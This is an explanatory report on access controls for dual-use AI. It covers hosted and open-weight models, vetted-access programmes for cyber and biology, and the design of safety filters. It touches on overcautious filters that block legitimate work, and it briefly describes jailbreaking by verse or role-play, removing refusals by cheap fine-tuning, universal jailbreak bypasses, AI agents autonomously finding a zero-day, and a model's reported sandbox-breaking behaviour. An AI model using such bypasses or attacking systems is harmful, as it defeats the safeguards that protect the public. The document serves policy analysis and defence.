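# Access controls and lawful access for dual-use AI

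## Dual-use AI and what it means to control access

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that can be used for civilian or defensive work and also for attacks, weapons development or other military work. A model that can fix flaws in computer code can also help someone exploit them, and some of the knowledge used to develop a vaccine can also be used to make a pathogen. Access controls are the rules on who may use such a system and for what, and the means of enforcing those rules. AI developers write many of the rules, and governments and the organisations that buy AI write others.

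The term "dual use" came to AI largely from export law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), a section of the Export Administration Regulations, applies it to items that have civil uses as well as uses in terrorism, military work or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, which EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises, covers items usable for both civil and military purposes and expressly includes software and technology. Both definitions classify whole items, which suits a machine tool better than a general-purpose AI model, because one model has many abilities, most of them harmless. For AI, the more useful unit is the dual-use capability, a single ability that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a similar approach, defining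 dual-use science by what people can do with the research, for instance in healthcare or in building a biological weapon.

### One flaw, two uses

Some mistakes in software that stores medical records let outsiders read or change data they shouldn't be able to access. Security engineers call these mistakes vulnerabilities. Suppose someone asks a model to read a hospital system's code, and the model finds a vulnerability. Its answer identifies the faulty code, the input that triggers the fault, and the data an outsider could then reach. To write a patch, the software's maintainers need the same facts that an attacker needs to break in, so the answer alone does not show whether it will be used for defense or attack.

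Both halves of this story happened in 2026, with different programs. In April the security firm AISLE (2026) announced that its AI analyser had found 39 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, an open-source records system that more than 100,000 medical providers use for more than 200 million patients. An attacker could have used them to read and rewrite patient data. The maintainers patched all 39. SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* reports that two were rated critical and 38 received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AISLE's headline overstates the severity by calling all 38 critical.

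Amazon's security researchers found a server that someone, probably linked to China, had used in September to run AI agents against universities in East Asia. The operator supplied only network addresses and a goal, and the agents chose each step, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. Most of the campaign failed, including one attempt that took 148 actions over 16 hours and another that tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. Then the agents reached a server running MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical scans, and found a flaw that nobody had reported. They went from mapping the program to writing files to the server in about 11 minutes, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*. The agents ran on Cairn, a free dual-use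 framework built for penetration testing, the authorised hacking that companies pay for to test their own defences.

Attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, but defenders have more work to do with it. An attacker needs only one unpatched server, while defenders have to write a patch, release it and wait for every operator to install it. The MONAI Label maintainers merged a fix into their source code on 19 October, but more than a month later there was still no corrected version to install, as The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) pointed out. Operators could do little except cut their servers off from untrusted networks and turn on the program's login, which is off by default. On 23 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies three days to deal with the flaw.

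Because of this difference in labour, the security engineer Eric Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), he expects attackers with similar tools to find many of the same flaws before patches reach the people who need them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) offers a more hopeful reading. It notes that defenders can also use the properties that help attackers, such as code comprehension and sustained parallel search, and cites the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI can be a net gain for security if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as their adversaries. The two positions are compatible, since both depend on who gets the answer first, which access control is meant to influence, and on how fast they can act on it.

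A developer that cannot treat users differently must either release a dual-use capability to everyone and accept the misuse, or withhold it from everyone and lose the benefit. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls this the dual-use dilemma and defines access control, an older term from computer security, as restricting resources according to each user's authorisation. Reading requests more carefully does not remove the dilemma, because a maintainer and an intruder can type the same words, so the developer also has to know something about who is asking.

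### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

Control over an AI model depends first on where the model is stored. A modern model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights by repeatedly adjusting them against a vast body of data. Rescorla puts the cost of the initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning, a little further training that adjusts a finished model, is relatively cheap. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights therefore obtains most of what that money bought.

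With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and users reach them over the internet through a chat window or a programming interface. Customers never hold the model itself. As of July 2026 all of the most capable models were of this kind, by Rescorla's account. Hosting lets the developer surround the model with safeguards, meaning trained refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with certain tasks. A request passes through them in order:

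1. The prompt arrives, usually tied to an account, and a filter checks it for forbidden subjects.
2. The model answers, or refuses because its training taught it to refuse requests of that sort.
3. A second filter checks the answer before the user sees it.
4. The service keeps a record, which the developer can search later for patterns of misuse.

The developer can change any of these steps overnight, for example by tightening a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model, but it cannot take back an answer the model has already given. If the model described a flaw in a hospital system to an attacker on Monday, the attacker will still know about the flaw after the developer closes the account on Tuesday.

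Safeguards on hosted models also fail in ordinary use. People get around them by jailbreaking, which means wording prompts so that the model produces what its developer meant it to refuse. Rescorla's examples include rewriting the request as verse and asking the model to play a role. He rates the safeguards as modestly effective, with neither developers nor jailbreakers having won so far. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million such exchanges to one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. That is heavy traffic for one customer but a very small share of a large service's total, since OpenAI alone was reportedly handling over 2 billion queries a day in 2025.

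An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer's filters and monitoring are part of the hosted service, so they don't come with the download. The model's trained refusals do, but a user can train them away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gathers the experiments on this point. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred training examples in another experiment. Llama 2 is now old, but the finding has held up. Rescorla reports that versions of popular open-weight models without refusals are widely available and have lost little of their usefulness. Hosted models have a related weakness. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from one through the fine-tuning service its developer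 sold. The developer could change or close that service, but nobody can do the same for weights that someone has already downloaded.

Unlike hosting, release is therefore irreversible. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies will keep working. Methods of attack can improve during that time, so a model that looked safe at release may not stay safe. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testers to judge open-weight models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning, as well as by how they behave as released.

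Keeping weights private does not guarantee lasting control either. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls stop working once models become widely available, because even restricted models can leak and other developers can build equivalents. According to the Singapore Consensus, the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best private ones. Restricting a hosted model therefore mostly controls who has a capability until something similar is free to download. Openness also has benefits, including safety research by outsiders and a wider spread of power. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration weighed the risks and benefits and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities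 grew.

### Where control applies, and who applies it

A control can act in four places: the weights, the hosted service, the chips that run the model, and the user's identity and records.

| Place | What a control does there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keeps the file secret and guards it against theft, or limits what the model learns before release | Copies already in other hands |
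| Hosted service | Filters prompts and answers, limits the volume of use, closes accounts | Models that people run on their own machines |
| Chips | Limits who can buy or operate the processors that large models need | Small models that run on a laptop |
| Identity and records | Ties requests to a known person and keeps a history of them | Borrowed or stolen accounts, and people who need no account |

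Controls at these places have different limits and risks. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control access through the service or the user's identity, which leaves only the chips. Rescorla notes that attackers who turn to open-weight models have to supply their own computing infrastructure, which for the most capable models still means specialised hardware. Identity controls create new sensitive records that need protection. When a hospital's security team uses a model to look for flaws, the developer's records end up containing a list of the hospital's weaknesses.

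Developers hold the most direct control because they decide whether to publish the weights, what the filters block and which customers to vet. States act on developers through export rules, legal orders and agreements. For example, US Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, instructs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". State controls can also affect other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that another government's export decision could cut a country's defenders off from the models they rely on while their adversaries keep theirs.

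Customers also control access to AI. A hospital that buys access to a model decides which staff receive accounts, which records the model may read and whether an AI agent may change anything without approval. These rules apply only within the hospital. But the hospital knows which employees have a reason to test its records system, and the developer usually does not.

### Trusted parties, lawful access and lawful use

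Three arrangements look alike, because each gives somebody more than the public gets, and discussions of AI policy often run them together.

A trusted party is a person or organisation that receives more access than the public after vetting or selection. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is one scheme for granting such access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes it as a middle course between a closed model and a freely available one, in which security workers verify their identity to gain capabilities that the ordinary service restricts. The developer grants this access by choice and can withdraw it.

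Lawful access is access to a system or its data that the state obtains under legal authority. Security engineers often call it exceptional access. Suppose police investigating an attack on a hospital serve a warrant on an AI developer for the suspect's stored prompts. The developer must hand them over whether or not it trusts the police, unless it successfully challenges the warrant in court. Forced disclosure of evidence in a private lawsuit is not lawful access in this sense, as when a US court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the New York Times. That case does show that courts can order a company to disclose the records it keeps.

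A lawful-use term is a contract clause that lets a government customer use a model for any lawful purpose. The US military has sought such terms from AI developers. If a defence ministry signs a contract with this clause, and the developer's ordinary policy forbids help with choosing targets, that policy no longer binds the ministry. The clause does not give the ministry a right to read other customers' prompts. It also does not change the model, which may still refuse some requests because of its training. To get past those refusals, the ministry would need a less restricted model, which is a version or setting with some safeguards removed for chosen users.

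The same government can play all three roles, which is one source of the confusion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine new models before other trusted partners receive them. The review is voluntary, so the government is acting as a trusted party. If a statute compelled developers to open their models for inspection, the same examination would be lawful access.

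Privileged access is a broader term for any route into a system or its capabilities that a chosen party has and ordinary users lack. It includes both trusted-party access and lawful access. A lawful-use term counts as privileged access only when the developer also supplies a less restricted model or some other special route, because permission alone does not provide access.

In the long dispute over encryption, many security engineers have argued that privileged access, even for a party with good intentions, weakens security for every user. This claim should be tested separately for AI models, AI chips and stored user data, because it may be true of some and not others.

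## Trusted-access programmes run by AI developers

A trusted-access programme is a developer's scheme for giving vetted applicants capabilities that the public version of a model blocks. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set up such programmes for cybersecurity and biology. The cybersecurity programmes have the longer record and provide the best evidence of what privileged access achieves in practice.

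### From structured access to differential access

In 2022, the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane laid the groundwork for trusted-access programmes with a paper on "structured access", in which an interface limits what people can do with a model. This approach, now familiar from hosted models, was a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it secret, the two options developers mostly argued about at the time.

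In its simplest form, structured access sets the same limits for every user. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued for different limits for different users. It named the strategy differential access, which means giving defenders better or earlier access than likely attackers. It described three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

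- Promote access: the developer spreads a low-risk capability widely and encourages defenders to take it up.
- Manage access: the developer offers a riskier capability only to some users, or only under conditions.
- Deny by default: the developer withholds the capability from almost everyone.

Even the strictest approach gives defenders priority access. The strategy gives them a head start, so its value depends on how they use the time. In cybersecurity, the clearest measure is how many flaws they fix.

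### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the first group had about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser by launch day. It expected other developers to build equally capable models soon.

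Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that the company kept Mythos Preview private because no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The report also gathers early evidence of the model's abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found it to be the first to complete both of the institute's simulations of a multi-step cyberattack. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the exploit to forge the certificate that verifies a website's identity, and so to run a perfect imitation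 of a bank's site.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a fantastic public relations move and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. But an attacker also has to turn a flaw into an exploit, a way of using it to make a program do something unauthorised. The research group Epoch AI treats this as a separate skill and, after collecting about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. Both claims can be true. If so, there is more reason to restrict exploit writing than to restrict the search for flaws, which many public models can already do.

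On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and the country's infrastructure, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after private companies began using it.

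A week after the expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class models. Fable 5 passed requests on certain high-risk subjects in cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filter might divert some legitimate security work. A cautious public release creates demand for a version open to vetted users, because the people the filter wrongly stops are often defenders.

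In August Anthropic opened a route that requires less trust in the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when someone can prompt the model directly. Enterprise customers could now have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask it for an exploit. Security companies began to build the model into their products on the same principle. This is close to Shevlane's original idea, since the interface provides most of the protection and the developer needs to know less about who is using it. But defenders get only the outputs that somebody planned for. A team that needs to prove a flaw is exploitable to persuade its managers to shut down a server still needs direct access to the model.

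### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and aimed it at a wider public. Individuals could qualify through an automated identity check, while a limited set of organisations received more permissive models. In April OpenAI set out to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. This model refused fewer requests and could examine compiled software, the form in which most programs are sold, without the source code.

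Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed the first participants. The list leans towards large firms such as Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and CrowdStrike, but OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to its grant programme, with security firms such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits among the first recipients. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which test models rather than defend networks.

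OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to show how the access levels differed as of May. When a user asks for a working exploit to check that a patch holds, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and may offer a scanner for affected versions instead. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. When the user then asks for an attack on a live server, the Trusted Access version declines, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead.

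The last request is hard to judge because it is legitimate only if the user has permission to attack that server. OpenAI writes that broader access will require more confidence about who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check establishes only who the user is. For the rest, OpenAI relies on monitoring, agreed limits on each customer's use, and blocks that stop even vetted defenders from getting help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

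GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. Its successor of 5 November, GPT-6 Cyber, was a larger step in capability. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. The model developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, against 166 for an earlier OpenAI model with the same tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI classed the model's cyber capabilities as Critical on its own risk scale, up from High for the previous cyber model. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a programme for approved security users, and plans to extend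 access to the rest. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes the small first group to fears that the model could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began its own programme for vetted security workers, the Cyber Verification Program, in the spring of 2026. At first it had one level and loosened the safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos remained available through Glasswing. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the tiers exist because the safeguards on the public models block most cyber work, including some that defenders need to do.

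The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's two levels of trusted access. A phishing-resistant login uses something a fake login page cannot capture, such as a physical security key.

| Access level | Who can get it | Work it opens | Login and security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Multi-factor login and access keys replaced at least every seven days; phishing-resistant login from 15 December 2026 |
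| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, controls on outbound network traffic, background checks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
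| OpenAI: general model with Trusted Access | Verified individuals and teams | Code review, malware analysis, checking that patches work | Identity verification |
| OpenAI: dedicated cyber models | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | Authorised red teaming and penetration testing | Stronger verification and phishing-resistant login |

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the process. For example, when a small firm that tests hospitals' defences wants Red Team Access, one of its administrators applies for the whole firm, proves their own identity and supplies the company's legal name, address and registration number. The firm then has to show that it does this work. A recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities or a recognised testing accreditation would be enough. Without any such proof, the firm needs a business registration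 at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team has a different list of requirements, including confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

The firm also attests that it meets the security conditions. Anthropic can check a registration number against a public register, but it relies on the applicant's statements for conditions such as background checks and control of devices. Those conditions matter because an intruder who stole an account at a vetted firm would gain all the access the firm had been granted.

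Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. It reviews Specialized applications with the US government and sets no target time for them. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier gets that tier while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

After approval, the firm's administrator must assign the new access to a particular workspace and add the named testers before anyone can use it. If the firm exceeds its limit of 75 users, every workspace loses the access until the number falls. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so to test a hospital's systems the firm must apply again for permission to serve clients. Under the usual form of that permission, the hospital receives a finished report that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the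 model or sees its raw output.

Monitoring continues for as long as access lasts. Enrolled customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and human reviewers look at requests that automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it can remove customers who serve clients without approval. Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

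*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the tiers using Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 multi-stage attack tasks. Without the programme, the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 tasks. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Moving from Defense to Red Team Access therefore unblocks far more tasks than moving from the public model to Defense Access. For tasks like these, Red Team customers face no technical barrier, so protection against misuse depends on vetting them beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

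### The biological counterparts

Both developers also vet users in biology. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for people and organisations whose work its biological safeguards obstruct. It introduced the programme with Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as the public Fable 5.1 but with more permissive safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research.

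Membership of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, and the biological ones stay in force at every tier. This follows from how vetting works, since a certificate in penetration testing is decent evidence that somebody tests networks for a living, but not that they work in a secure laboratory. The benefits of access are also harder to measure in biology. Anyone can check whether a patch closes a software flaw, but it may take years to establish the value of a promising drug candidate.

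### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Within about six weeks, the first 50 or so Glasswing participants had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by participants between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. Participants and maintainers had rated more than 33,000 of the total high or critical. The true number may be several times larger, because the figure comes from a survey that only some participants answered. Fewer than half of them disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

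Anthropic has published figures for each stage of the open-source scans. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

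Patches did not catch up over the summer. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a security company, tracks Anthropic's public ledger of these findings and calls the numbers damning. On 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates.

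These numbers are bad, but 217 fixes understates the whole project's total. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in batches, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Garrity has separately found 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that trace back to Anthropic. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox already exceed the ledger's total, so the ledger clearly misses much of what participants repair in their own products. Including findings that remain private also makes the fix rate misleadingly low, since maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not been told about.

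The contrast between Mozilla and the ledger suggests that flaws are harder to fix in projects without paid engineers. An organisation that has such engineers and searches its own code can fix what it finds. Anthropic's Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, helped companies patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Their maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Maintainers also had to assess reports that didn't describe vulnerabilities. Those of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had ruled on 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's later open-source scanner. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity.

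Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that became public. Garrity knows of two among the 442 that have been exploited. Defenders may have had enough warning, or most of the flaws may never have been attractive to attackers. In another VulnCheck count, which Todd cites, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, roughly the rate for vulnerabilities in general. This gives some support to the second explanation. Neither count covers the many flaws that are still secret and unpatched, which an attacker with a similar model would be most likely to find first.

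Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. In June it planned to shift its support steadily from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently, and launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. Supplying access to a strong model was evidently the easier part of differential access. The defenders who most need a head start often have the fewest people to use it.

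### Who chooses the defenders

Developers decide which defenders receive their best tools and which go without. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the kingmakers of cybersecurity, and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot match. Developers also have a commercial interest in the choice, because the organisations they admit are customers. They have no general duty to put public protection first, as CISA's late admission illustrates.

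OpenAI wants access to be decided by clear criteria and automated identity checks, not case by case. It does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is a fair position for the lower levels of Trusted Access, where an individual can qualify through an identity check, but a weaker one for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released first to a group it selected.

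Anthropic chose the first Glasswing participants reasoning that flaws in their software endanger everyone who depends on it. This argument has force, because a repair by Microsoft or Mozilla also protects people outside the programme. But choosing participants this way does not help a hospital whose records system comes from a small supplier. The October expansion was partly a response to this gap, and Todd lists regional hospitals, municipal utilities and small security firms among those who can now apply for Defense Access. Published criteria also let rejected applicants see what evidence was missing, although Anthropic still makes the final decision.

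IAPS has proposed a federal scheme that would move part of the decision about who gets access from companies to the government. Elected representatives could question a public body about whom it had left out, and that body would have no product to sell to the organisations it chose. However, officials would gain influence over who receives the strongest defensive tools, and a federal scheme would not by itself help defenders in other countries.

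At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This made the choice of trusted parties more important, because while the pause lasts, outside defenders can get new Anthropic frontier models only through restricted access.

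## Giving different users different capabilities

Once a developer has vetted a user, it needs a technical way to give that user capabilities the public doesn't get. It can leave a capability in the model and block most people from using it, or it can keep the capability out of the version most people use. Commercial services mainly block use, with trained refusals and filters, because a single model can then serve everyone. Keeping the capability out is harder to get around, but it has been expensive, and the evidence for cheaper methods comes from models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

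### Trained refusals

During fine-tuning, developers train a model on examples of requests it should refuse. This costs little, needs no extra software when the model runs, and stops many people who ask plainly for help with a weapon or an attack.

Refusals fail partly because people can word a request in endless ways. Rescorla points out that free-form text is hard to check against a policy, and that a model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a refusal in testing does not guarantee one in use. Models also refuse innocent requests, which encourages honest users to rephrase and press harder in ways that can look a lot like jailbreaks.

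*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* observes that refusal training also changes the model's answers but leaves the underlying ability intact. Because the refusals are part of the weights, they apply to everyone who uses those weights. A hospital's penetration tester gets the same refusal as an intruder unless the developer trains a more permissive version.

### Filters on requests and answers

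A filter is separate from the model, so the developer can turn it on for one account and off for another. The filters on Anthropic's strongest models are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort content into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revises a classifier. Staff write rules for what to allow and what to block, ask experts to comment, produce training examples from the rules, retrain the classifier and check that it still catches harmful requests.

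It is difficult to decide how strict a classifier should be, because a loose one misses dangerous requests and a strict one blocks harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately errs on the strict side, blocking some requests that are very likely harmless. An example from biology shows why a company might do this. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner could ask for help with the same step and call it drug research.

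When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the safety margin covered almost all of biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users had harmless questions blocked and some sessions stopped mid-task. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, so most users got a poorer answer rather than none. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and cut these handovers in biology by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked.

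Filters can also lower a model's measured performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long coding tasks, the September version scored 55.8% with the public safeguards and 60.9% with the looser ones for vetted users.

It is harder to measure how well filters resist deliberate attack. Before the June launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filters across many kinds of request. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, within about three weeks of the launch, a bypass technique had led to US export controls on the model and Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.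 A clean test result therefore shows only that the testers did not find a bypass in the time they had. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic again released one model under two names, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so buyers cannot get the looser version by paying more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair more precisely calls them "two configurations" of one model.

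Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic rates the new safeguards as equally robust as the old ones.

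Blocks can fall because the filter is more accurate or because the rule is more permissive, and the published figures do not always separate the two. Cyber interventions had already fallen by about 60% per session with Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic began to let the public version look for vulnerabilities, though it still blocked exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs. Opening some previously vetted work to public users would have reduced blocks even if the classifier had been no better at telling requests apart.

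Selling one model in two configurations lets Anthropic train it once and move customers between versions without building anything new. The drawback is that Fable contains everything Mythos does, so anyone who gets past Fable's filters reaches the full model, and anyone who stole the weights could run it without the filters.

### Why a good filter blocks mostly innocent people

Malicious requests are rare, which limits how well any filter can work. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

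- The filter stops 95 malicious requests and misses 5.
- It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, or 9,999.
- Of the 10,094 blocked requests, fewer than 1 in 100 are malicious.

Better engineering reduces the problem but does not solve it. Even if the filter wrongly blocked only 0.1% of legitimate requests, it would still block about 1,000 of them along with the same 95 malicious ones.

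The chance that a blocked request is malicious depends on who sent it, even though a block is equally strong evidence for every user. Dividing the filter's 95% catch rate by its 1% error rate gives 95, so a block multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 95. For the whole public, those odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to 95 to 9,999, a chance of about 1%. Among newly opened anonymous accounts, where perhaps 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, the chance after a block is about 9%. Among vetted hospitals, where the figure might be 1 in 100,000, it is about 0.1%.

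Suppose that 6,000 of the 9,999 wrongly blocked requests and 2 of the 95 malicious requests the filter caught came from the accounts of vetted security teams, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. The developer then turns the filter off for those accounts.

| | Filter applies to everyone | Vetted accounts exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 95 | 93 |
| Malicious requests missed | 5 | 7 |
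| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | 3,999 |

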